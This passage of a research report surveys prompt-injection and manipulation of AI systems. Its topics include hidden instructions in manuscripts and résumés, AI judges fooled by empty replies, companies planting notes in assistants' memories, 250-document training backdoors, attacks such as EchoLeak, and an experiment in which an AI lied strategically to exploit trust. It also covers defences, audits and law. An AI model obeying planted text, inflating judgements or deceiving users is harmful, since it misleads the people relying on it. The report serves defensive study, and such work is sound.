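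Gray Swan is more independent, though not fully. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the laboratories Gray Swan serves. The company sells Shade, the automated attacker that Anthropic used in its coding and computer-use tests, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful outputs and tool use. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan therefore has reasons to find weaknesses, since they create demand for its products, but also reasons not to offend its customers.

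Gray Swan (2026) says that, for its public results, it pays for the tests itself, keeps control of the findings and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. These are sensible precautions. Gray Swan also keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them, but this stops outsiders from checking their quality. In the contest, each participating laboratory received the successful attacks on its own models. That helps developers repair weaknesses, but it may also help their models do well on later tests of the same kind without becoming much harder for a stranger to fool.

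Rival testers have interests too. PromptArmor promotes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack works against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's figure of 2.5% contradicts this.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. In a 2025 Gray Swan challenge, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). Attacks from that challenge became a standard benchmark, which Anthropic retired the following year because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Scores that high can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, but replacing the benchmark makes it hard to measure progress over time.

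Comparison between developers is harder still because they disclose different things. VentureBeat set out what four of them publish about prompt injection. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results from an outside benchmark, from Shade and from its browser test, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 relied on an internal test of connections to outside services. VentureBeat's headline featured the 31% of attempts that succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent, a figure it knew only because Anthropic had released it. Developers who publish less avoid such headlines, which discourages disclosure.

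Small choices in a test can change the results as much as switching models. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models against attacks on long computer tasks. Overall, a language model judging the results counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while automatic checks for specific traces of harm counted 15.4%. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* (2026) reports that persistent users got xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to break its safety rules in 88.3% of conversations with its reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. In the same study, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% when attackers sent a single message to 16.2% when they could continue the conversation, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The Cisco attacks were jailbreaks, but a ranking of models by resistance to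 prompt injection could shift in the same way.

### A score that someone could rely on

A useful score has to measure the system that people will use, with the same model, settings and safeguards. It also has to come from tests in which the attackers knew about those safeguards and had time to work around them. Anthropic reports results with and without safeguards, which is good practice because it shows how much of the resistance depends on safeguards that a customer might switch off.

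Testers should publish the number of scenarios and the number of attempts and successes in each. Readers can then work out the margin of error and see whether the failures occurred in work like their own. The number of attacks is much less informative, because thousands may be rewordings of a few tricks, as the PIPETTE experiments suggested. Testers should also report how much ordinary work the system completed.

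Cost may be a better unit than percentages for some decisions, because it can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reports spending about $58 to find a jailbreak that reliably got Grok 4.5 to comply with a whole category of dangerous requests, and about $278 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so a more inventive attacker might spend less.

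Sol's result also shows why a score for one kind of attack shouldn't be relied on for another. Sol withstood every jailbreak in FAR.AI's search, but on Gray Swan's benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against it 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Chen and colleagues estimate that each successful attack on their hardened model costs $34.90. For prompt injection, that cost would deter hardly anyone who hoped to redirect a payment of several thousand pounds.

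Scores are also temporary, because a new attack can invalidate them, as the ring attack did for KataGo. Testing therefore has to continue after a product's release, with rewards large enough to attract skilled people. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. That is a considerable increase on $40,000 but still less than the balance of the office's account in the example.

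Current tests meet enough of these conditions to support some decisions. They can expose a weak model, since an attack success rate of 94.3% within 15 attempts is clear evidence of weakness even if the measurement is imprecise. They can also show that a safeguard helps, as when the number of broken scenarios for Opus 4.8 fell from 81 to one. They cannot yet show that an assistant is safe with powers whose misuse would be ruinous. They also don't help the conference with an AI reviewer much, because its organizers need to know how often a planted sentence would change a verdict, while the benchmark behind Opus 5's 2.0% counts harmful actions such as leaking data or moving money.

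## Whether limits on action protect work whose product is a judgement

The conference's AI reviewer needs no tools. It reads a manuscript and returns a rating and comments, and an author who manipulates it wants only a higher rating. A permission check like the one that stops a mail assistant from paying a stranger can confirm that the rating lies between 1 and 10, but a manipulated 8 would still pass. Restricting the reviewer to "accept" or "reject" prevents it from leaking a password, but the author can still manipulate it into answering "accept". CaMeL's fixed plans don't prevent this kind of manipulation either.

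A manipulated judgement is also harder to notice afterwards than a manipulated action. A payment to an unknown account stands out in a log, whereas a generous review of a weak paper looks like any other generous review.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints (manuscripts posted publicly, often before formal review). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers, with the instructions in white or microscopic type. Most asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three dictated the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched for known phrases in public versions, and an author can plant text in the submitted file and remove it before posting.

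One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke a ban on AI. Lin replies that a trap needs only an instruction that exposes the reviewer, such as a request to review some other paper, and that the hidden texts consistently favoured their authors. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes the same distinction. Its *Publication Ethics* permits hidden text that only detects AI use, but treats hidden text meant to win a favourable review as misconduct, even where the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, just as offering a bribe is misconduct even though reviewers may not take bribes. ICML found a handful of cases among its accepted papers in 2025 and reported the authors, but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away.

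In 2026, ICML hid text of its own to detect reviews written with AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that for each paper they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both in the review. They detected 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. ICML rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

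The trap also tests the attack under real conditions. In trials before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But that instruction was only to use two harmless phrases, and models may be less willing to follow an instruction to praise a bad paper.

Traps can also hurt innocent authors. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid similar text in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that one reviewer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text.

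A ban on AI reviewing doesn't remove the target for manipulation, because some reviewers use AI anyway. In an anonymous survey of ICML participants reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5% of responding reviewers under a total ban said they had used AI. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment comparing the two policies and found nearly identical acceptance rates, 27.0% and 26.5%. Limited AI help therefore didn't make the conference more lenient overall, but an average over thousands of mostly honest papers can't show what happens to the few that someone has tampered with.

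### How far planted text moves a review

The largest effects come from Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025). He had ten models each review 1,000 papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2024 under three conditions: with nothing added, with a short planted instruction to praise the paper, and with one to criticise it. The table shows the share of ratings at "borderline accept" or better for some of the models. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

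| Model | Nothing planted | Planted praise | Planted criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

More than half of the ratings from the last two models were numbers that don't exist on the conference's form. These models look robust because they ignored the planted instruction, but they ignored the conference's instructions too, which makes them unsuitable as reviewers.

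Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a real hidden instruction on two papers and could not show any effect, because the model already rated them at 8 or above. Lin cites an earlier study that found a larger effect, with the average rising from 5.34 to 7.99.

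Part of the disagreement comes from the models' leniency. When a model already approves of 94% of papers, an author can gain little by planting praise, but planted criticism changes the same model's verdicts much more because they have room to fall. Placement may explain some of the rest. Keuper put the planted text before the paper, and *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that ratings varied most with the instruction's location, while repeating it made little difference. The wording of the reviewer's request also matters. In Lin's tests, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

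Leniency is a problem for the conference even without an attack. If a reviewer approves nearly everything, the conference learns almost nothing about a paper from its approval.

### Undeserved marks from AI judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, both to compare models and to decide what a model in training should learn. These AI judges matter here because researchers can often check their verdicts against a known right answer, which nobody can do for a review of a manuscript.

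*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested AI judges on answers with no content. GPT-4o marked a reply consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Two large open models did so 60% to 90% of the time when the reply was a stock phrase that announced reasoning but gave none. These replies contain no instruction, so training a judge to ignore planted commands would not address them. The researchers also trained judges that resisted this particular trick.

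Attackers can also search for short phrases that raise the mark of any answer they are appended to. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by Raina and colleagues in which phrases of two to five tokens succeeded up to about 70% of the time. They found the phrases using a small stand-in model. A filter for improbable wording helped only modestly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared 15 attacks and 8 defences and found that adding fake reasoning to the answer was one of the most consistently successful attacks.

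### Ten applicants for one job

Recruiters increasingly have language models rank résumés. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. One applicant's résumé contained either a sentence of empty praise or an explicit instruction to rank that person above everyone else. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places gained.

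| Planted text | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, equal applicants | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Instruction, equal applicants | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Praise, weaker applicant in the mixed pool | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction, weaker applicant in the mixed pool | 6.5 | 2.6 |

The gain of 6.5 places is the most worrying. If a model ranks the five weaker applicants last, their average position is eighth, so a gain of that size moves one of them to or near the top.

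When more applicants planted text, each gained less, and among equal applicants the benefit had almost vanished once eight in ten did it. Arithmetic alone requires some decline. The ten positions always add up to 55, so every place that one applicant gains is a place that others lose, and if all ten plant the same text the average gain must be zero. If *k* of the *N* applicants gain *g* places each, the honest ones lose

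*k* *g* / (*N* − *k*)

places on average. When one applicant in ten gains four places, the other nine lose less than half a place each, so few of them would notice. When five gain two places each, the five honest applicants lose two each, which gives them a reason to start planting text as well.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text intended to influence screening in about 1%. In the longer of their two collections, the share rose from 0.6–0.8% in 2019–2023 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language models did much screening, presumably to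 satisfy software that counted keywords. The study did not measure how many of these attempts led to an interview.

This finding counts against defences that look only for commands. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 had hidden text. Two detectors caught 7 and 5 of these. The third caught 87, but it also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text. *ResumeShield* (2026) attributes the weakness in résumé screening to the model receiving applicants' text as if it were an instruction, and proposes keeping that text separate from instructions. That should help with the minority of hidden passages that contain commands, but not with a hidden list of skills, which a screener is supposed to read as data.

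### What assistants recommend

Anyone who publishes a web page can try to influence what an assistant says about them. According to Lin, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed in March 2023 that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

Businesses have since tried it for profit. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable notes in assistants' memories. Many used a website button that offered an AI summary of the page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and some may have used ready-made tools that anyone can download.

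Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The evidence therefore shows that ordinary companies want to do this and find it easy to attempt, but not how many recommendations they have changed. A customer could hardly tell that an assistant recommended a supplier because of a note it had stored weeks earlier, since the answer would look like the result of research.

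### Persuasion and ordinary advocacy

Visible text that contains no instructions can also mislead a judge. Suppose an author runs 20 experiments on a useless method, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%. If he reports only that one, every sentence in the manuscript may be true, and no filter will find anything wrong with the text.

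False authority exploits a judge's respect for status, for instance through a claim that a famous laboratory has confirmed a result. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on hidden prompts in peer review, summarises work that found AI reviewers prone to trusting such claims, favouring length and giving way when authors argue back. Human referees have the same faults, so a conference could reasonably ask whether AI reviewers' faults are worse.

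Planted pages that agree with each other exploit the sound habit of believing a claim more when several sources support it. Suppose a favourable page about a blender is twice as likely to appear if the blender is good as if it is bad. Five independent favourable pages then multiply the odds that it is good by 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. But if the manufacturer wrote all five and would have written them about any blender, they should leave the odds unchanged. An assistant that treats the pages as independent will overestimate the odds by a factor of 32, even if the pages contain no instructions.

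All of this resembles ordinary advocacy, in which sellers praise their products and authors put their best results first. One way to tell manipulation from advocacy is to ask whether the people relying on the judgement would object to the influence if they could see it and knew how it worked. Hidden text, invented facts and pages falsely presented as independent all fail this test. An openly one-sided argument passes, because readers know who wrote it and can discount it. ICML's exception for traps also fits the test, since the conference wants reviewers' AI use to be detected.

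Whether selective reporting is acceptable depends on what readers are entitled to expect. A journal that requires authors to report every experiment would object if they left out 19 of them, while nobody expects an advertisement to list a blender's faults.

The sentence of empty praise in Baxi and colleagues' experiment shows that an applicant can make a screener judge badly without acting unfairly. If the sentence is in plain view, a recruiter would disregard it, and the applicant who wrote it has done little wrong. But a screener that moves the applicant up four places because of it is not fit to rank anyone. Employers should therefore punish concealment and lies, and treat a screener's susceptibility to visible flattery as a defect to repair.

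### Manipulation before the task begins

A judgement can also be compromised before the system receives the case. Limits on action are useful here because saving something to memory is an action. A developer can require the user's approval before an assistant stores a rule about whom to trust, and can record which page or message each stored note came from. A check that only tests whether the instruction came from the user would miss the summary buttons, since they put their text in the user's own message box. Microsoft also advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

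No such check is available for training data. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, announced that 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The finding came from joint work with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

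The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. With 250 of these in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while otherwise behaving normally. With 100, none learned it reliably. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of their training text.

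Producing gibberish is a narrow behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Making an AI reviewer raise its rating whenever a manuscript used a certain phrase would take a more complex backdoor, which this experiment did not test. The attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set, and the effect would have to survive later training. But if the attack succeeded, ordinary testing would probably miss it, because the reviewer would misjudge only manuscripts that contained the phrase.

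### Reading the page as a person sees it

Hidden text is the easiest of these problems to solve. A reviewing system can turn each page into an image and read the words from that, so that white or microscopic text never reaches the model. Keuper found that software reading the images missed the hidden text, while tools that extracted text from the file picked it up. This defence does not need to recognise an attack, so rewording the hidden text does not get around it.

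A conference that also wants to catch offenders can compare the two versions and look for words that appear only in the file. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors on this principle. The cheaper one looks for tiny or camouflaged type and asks a language model about anything suspicious, at about $0.0001 per résumé. They estimate that 86% of the résumés it flags are real cases. The other uses a model to compare page images with the extracted text. It costs $0.013 per résumé and is right about 93% of the time. At that price, checking all 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 would cost about $330. The actual cost would be higher because papers are longer than résumés, but still small for a large conference.

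Some flags are false alarms caused by decorative text or file conversion, so a person should check them before anyone accuses an author. Reading from images also disables the conference's own traps.

### Three copies of one reviewer

Suppose the conference now asks three copies of its model to review each paper and goes with the majority. An author plants an instruction that has a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw in that model, and each run of a flawed model obeys it nine times in ten. A single review would be wrong 9% of the time. For the majority of three copies, the figure is

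0.1 × (0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1) ≈ 9.7%

The extra copies make a wrong verdict slightly more likely. If the flaw exists, at least two of the three are almost always fooled, and if it doesn't, one review would have been enough. Three reviewers who each had an independent 9% chance of being fooled would produce a wrong majority only 2.3% of the time.

Using different models helps less than their number suggests. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, they are worth about

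*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which 100 people had already labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The same measure gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the material.

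*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern among 21 AI judges of data for online shops, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family of related models and 0.34 between families. At those levels, three judges from one family are worth about 1.5 votes, and three from different families about 1.8. The panel of 21 beat each of its members, whereas in Kohli's study the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

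Both studies measured ordinary errors, and errors caused by a deliberate attack could be more or less correlated. Keuper's results are discouraging because his planted praise brought GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium all to 100% favourable ratings. A panel of the three, though from different companies, would have approved every paper unanimously. Reading the file in different ways would have protected the panel better than using different models.

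The effect of a manipulated rating also depends on how the ratings are combined. If two referees give a paper 3 and 5 and a manipulated one gives it 10, the average is 6, a borderline acceptance on the scale Keuper used. The median is 5, a borderline rejection. A median of three ratings can withstand one manipulated rating, but not two.

### Sources, audits and appeals

Neither page images nor panels help detect invented results, because the false claims are in the visible text that every reviewer reads. The conference needs information that the author doesn't control. It can look up each cited paper, ask for the data and code behind the main result, and have someone run the code on the data. In the same way, a shopping assistant can group pages by who owns or paid for them and count each group once. These checks take more work than reading a manuscript, and a careful forger can fabricate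 data too.

Random audits address some of the remaining risk. Suppose 1% of submissions contain manipulation, roughly the share among the résumés. If people examine 300 randomly chosen papers and recognise all the manipulation they see, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%. The conference would then know it has a problem, though most of the manipulated papers would still get through.

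To deter authors, audits need heavy penalties. If planted text raises an author's chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points and the conference audits 5% of papers, cheating stops paying only when the penalty is worth more than

0.95 × 0.4 / 0.05 = 7.6

acceptances. Rejecting the one paper would be far too mild, but a ban lasting several years might be enough.

The auditors also have to be good at the task and do it themselves. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large AI conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted in a paper. If a fifth of reviewers use AI despite a ban, some audits will repeat the error they are meant to catch.

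Appeals protect people against unfair rejection, and would help an author if a reviewer rejected their paper because of the conference's own hidden text. But an author whose paper didn't deserve acceptance won't appeal, and an applicant who lost a place to someone's planted praise doesn't know it happened. ICML now publishes the reviews of accepted papers, which at least lets outsiders object to a verdict that makes no sense.

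The nearest equivalent to a limit on action is a limit on how much the AI's judgement can affect a decision. Since its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has given every paper an AI review alongside the human ones, but Lin notes that the AI review includes no score. An author can still try to bias the AI's comments, but a comment affects the outcome only if it convinces a person, who can compare it with the paper in a way that isn't possible with a score alone.

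## Whether trust follows robustness in practice

Warranted trust depends on what a system can do, so people should rely on an AI system only as far as its robustness justifies. In practice, they may trust it for other reasons. An office worker might trust her mail assistant because she has read its test results, or because it writes well and nothing seems to have gone wrong.

Experiments suggest that people adjust their trust when they see a system fail. This would protect them well if successful manipulation were usually visible.

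### Failures that people can see

Some attackers want people to stop trusting a system that works. Lu, Li and colleagues studied this in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), in which 225 online workers sorted photographs of birds into nine categories. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. The AI was 96% accurate on ordinary photographs. In five of the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered the photograph so that the AI would get it wrong. They did not alter the photographs in the last ten tasks, and the AI was right on all of them.

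Some participants saw the attacks on random photographs, and others saw them on photographs that most people find easy to identify. Attacks on the easy photographs reduced participants' later agreement with the AI more, probably because people can tell that the AI is wrong about a bird they recognise. But the choice of photographs explained only about 2% of the variation in reliance. It made no clear difference whether the AI's wrong answer was random or chosen to be as far-fetched as possible.

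Because the AI was right in all ten later tasks, participants who rejected its advice in those tasks made a mistake. An attack can therefore do harm after it ends by making people ignore good advice. But every group in the experiment faced attacks, so the results don't show how far reliance fell overall or how long it would take to recover.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who wants to keep people's trust and exploit it. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, then learned the correct answer. The AI was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. After that, it chose when to lie, and it lied by agreeing with the team's most accurate player when that player was wrong. The players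 gave the AI fewer points as its failures accumulated, but the attacks still lowered the teams' scores.

One of the researchers' models of trust shows why recovery might be slow. It builds on earlier work in which a person's average trust in a machine is

(1 + *w*<sub>s</sub> *n*<sub>s</sub>) / (2 + *w*<sub>s</sub> *n*<sub>s</sub> + *w*<sub>f</sub> *n*<sub>f</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>s</sub> and *n*<sub>f</sub> are the numbers of successes and failures the person has observed, and the weights *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>f</sub> set how strongly the person reacts to each. Suppose both weights are 1. After eight successes and two failures, trust is 0.75. Five visible lies reduce it to 0.53, and the AI then needs 15 correct answers in a row to regain 0.75. But if nobody notices the five lies, they count as successes and trust rises to 0.82. The formula is only a rough guide. The version adapted for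 teams was less accurate at predicting how the students divided their points than assuming equal shares.

*Position*, a paper on human factors in attacks on AI advice, argues that people's trust in a model follows its performance, so an attack that causes errors also gives people a reason to stop relying on the model. If so, attackers who cause obvious errors soon lose their influence. But someone who asks an assistant to summarise a contract isn't given a correct answer to compare with the summary, as the trivia players were after every round.

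### Failures that people miss

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer to each one and a short explanation. The AI's answer was right for ten questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would rely on each answer, and said what they had based the rating on.

Participants judged by the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they used their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Across all questions, they trusted right answers about 0.37 points more, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But on hard questions, where they most needed help, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The same happened in biology and medicine, where the averages were 5.10 for wrong answers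 and 4.76 for right ones. The most persuasive explanations had a neutral tone and cited statistics or studies.

Although three-quarters of the answers were wrong, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Participants also rated their trust in AI generally before and after the session, and 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" while 10.9% moved the other way.

Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell after runs of detected attacks and recovered after runs of honest answers. This is weak evidence of recovery, because they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant gave a rating of 3 or lower. Someone who distrusted every answer would produce long runs of "detections" followed by more low ratings, without learning anything from the attacks.

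These are ratings, and people may act differently from how they rate. Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also measured decisions. Participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000, with help from an AI that showed how much each fact had contributed to its prediction. The researchers altered only the displayed contributions, not the prediction, to make people overestimate men's incomes and underestimate women's. In three of four kinds of task, people who saw altered explanations made significantly more unfair decisions on at least one measure. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the original explanations.

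*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the mail assistant's situation. In it, 303 people did realistic work with a manipulated agent. In one of the nine scenarios, participants chose a job candidate with the help of an agent that had read a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Technical specialists did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they checked the agent's procedure and paid less attention to the content of its answer.

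Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made it seem open about its risks. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and made checking easy. After the researchers showed participants the risk, more than 90% of those who perceived it said they would be more careful, but they may not do so. People may also be more alert when their own money is at stake than they were in a simulated office.

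Even so, with a detection rate this low, users can learn little about robustness from experience. Suppose two mail assistants each face one serious attack per user per year, and the attacks succeed 1% of the time against the first and 50% of the time against the second. If users notice 8.6% of the successful attacks, 99.9% of the first assistant's users and 95.7% of the second's will see nothing wrong that year.

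### Attacks outside the laboratory

Users' experience also depends on how often anyone attacks them. Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages containing known phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the text by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

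Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts by businesses to get assistants to promote them. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include some context. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page of text that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments by individuals, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

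The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. A single three-month increase is also a poor basis for a forecast, though at that rate the number would triple in a year. The archive leaves out most social media, everything behind a login, and private email, which is how an attacker would reach the mail assistant. Searching for known phrases is more likely to find crude attacks than skilful ones, which may partly explain the lack of sophistication Google found.

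In a separate search of public websites, the security company Forcepoint found attempts at fraud. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page gave complete details of a PayPal transaction to any agent able to make payments, and another tried to direct agents' payments to a donation link. Several sites used the same templates, which suggested to Forcepoint that some attackers share tools, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

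Researchers have shown that much more damaging attacks are possible. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. Even if she never opened it, a later question to Copilot could lead it to retrieve the email, and the instructions could then make it leak information from her files through a web address that her browser would load automatically. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

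*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in different ways within about ten days. One team, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could hijack Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a user's click. The assistant would then run one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's mail, documents and calendar. It would do this silently if the user had let it act without asking. The attack uses no planted instructions, so training the model to ignore them would not prevent it. Like EchoLeak, this was a demonstration by researchers, not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

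### What few recorded losses can mean

It is tempting to infer from a small number of recorded losses that the systems are robust. But the number of losses on record depends on several things:

recorded losses = *N* × *a* × *s* × *d*

*N* is the number of assistants with powers worth exploiting, *a* is the average number of attacks on each assistant per year, *s* is the share of attacks that succeed, and *d* is the share of successful attacks that someone notices and reports. Each of the four invented cases in the table produces ten recorded losses a year.

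| Explanation | *N* | *a* | *s* | *d* | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust assistants | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.002% | 50% | 20 |
| Few attacks | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1% | 50% | 20 |
| Little deployment | 2,000 | 1 | 1% | 50% | 20 |
| Poor detection | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

Only the first case gives a good reason to trust the assistants with more. Losses would rise 500-fold in the second case if attackers became as active as they are in the first, and in the third if a million people adopted the same assistant. In the fourth, the harm is already large, but nobody has counted it.

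Google's explanation combines the second and third cases. Google says attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits, and until recently these attacks were difficult and a manipulated system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their own work. Forcepoint likewise describes an AI browser that can only summarise as a low risk and one that can send email or make payments as a valuable target.

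The experiments with users also make it plausible that people are poor at detecting manipulation, particularly in work that produces a judgement, because a manipulated judgement leaves less trace than a false payment. Robustness probably partly explains why people trust the best current models, but it can't explain why they trust models that fail most tests.

### What law and official guidance require

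The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making robustness a condition of use. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection, though the wording is broad enough to cover it. The bank's screener is high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness, and so is software that ranks job applicants. An ordinary mail assistant or a conference's AI reviewer would not normally be high-risk.

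Developers have to meet Article 15's requirement before they put a high-risk system on the market, but how much resistance it demands depends on the circumstances and the risks. This is close to the view that trust should be proportional to a system's resistance against the attacker one can expect. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Until December 2027, Article 15 doesn't stop a bank from adopting a screening system that applicants can easily fool.

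In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as privacy and fairness. The framework is voluntary, and NIST expects organisations to make trade-offs between the characteristics. NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives developers a shared vocabulary and describes known defences, but it sets no minimum level of robustness.

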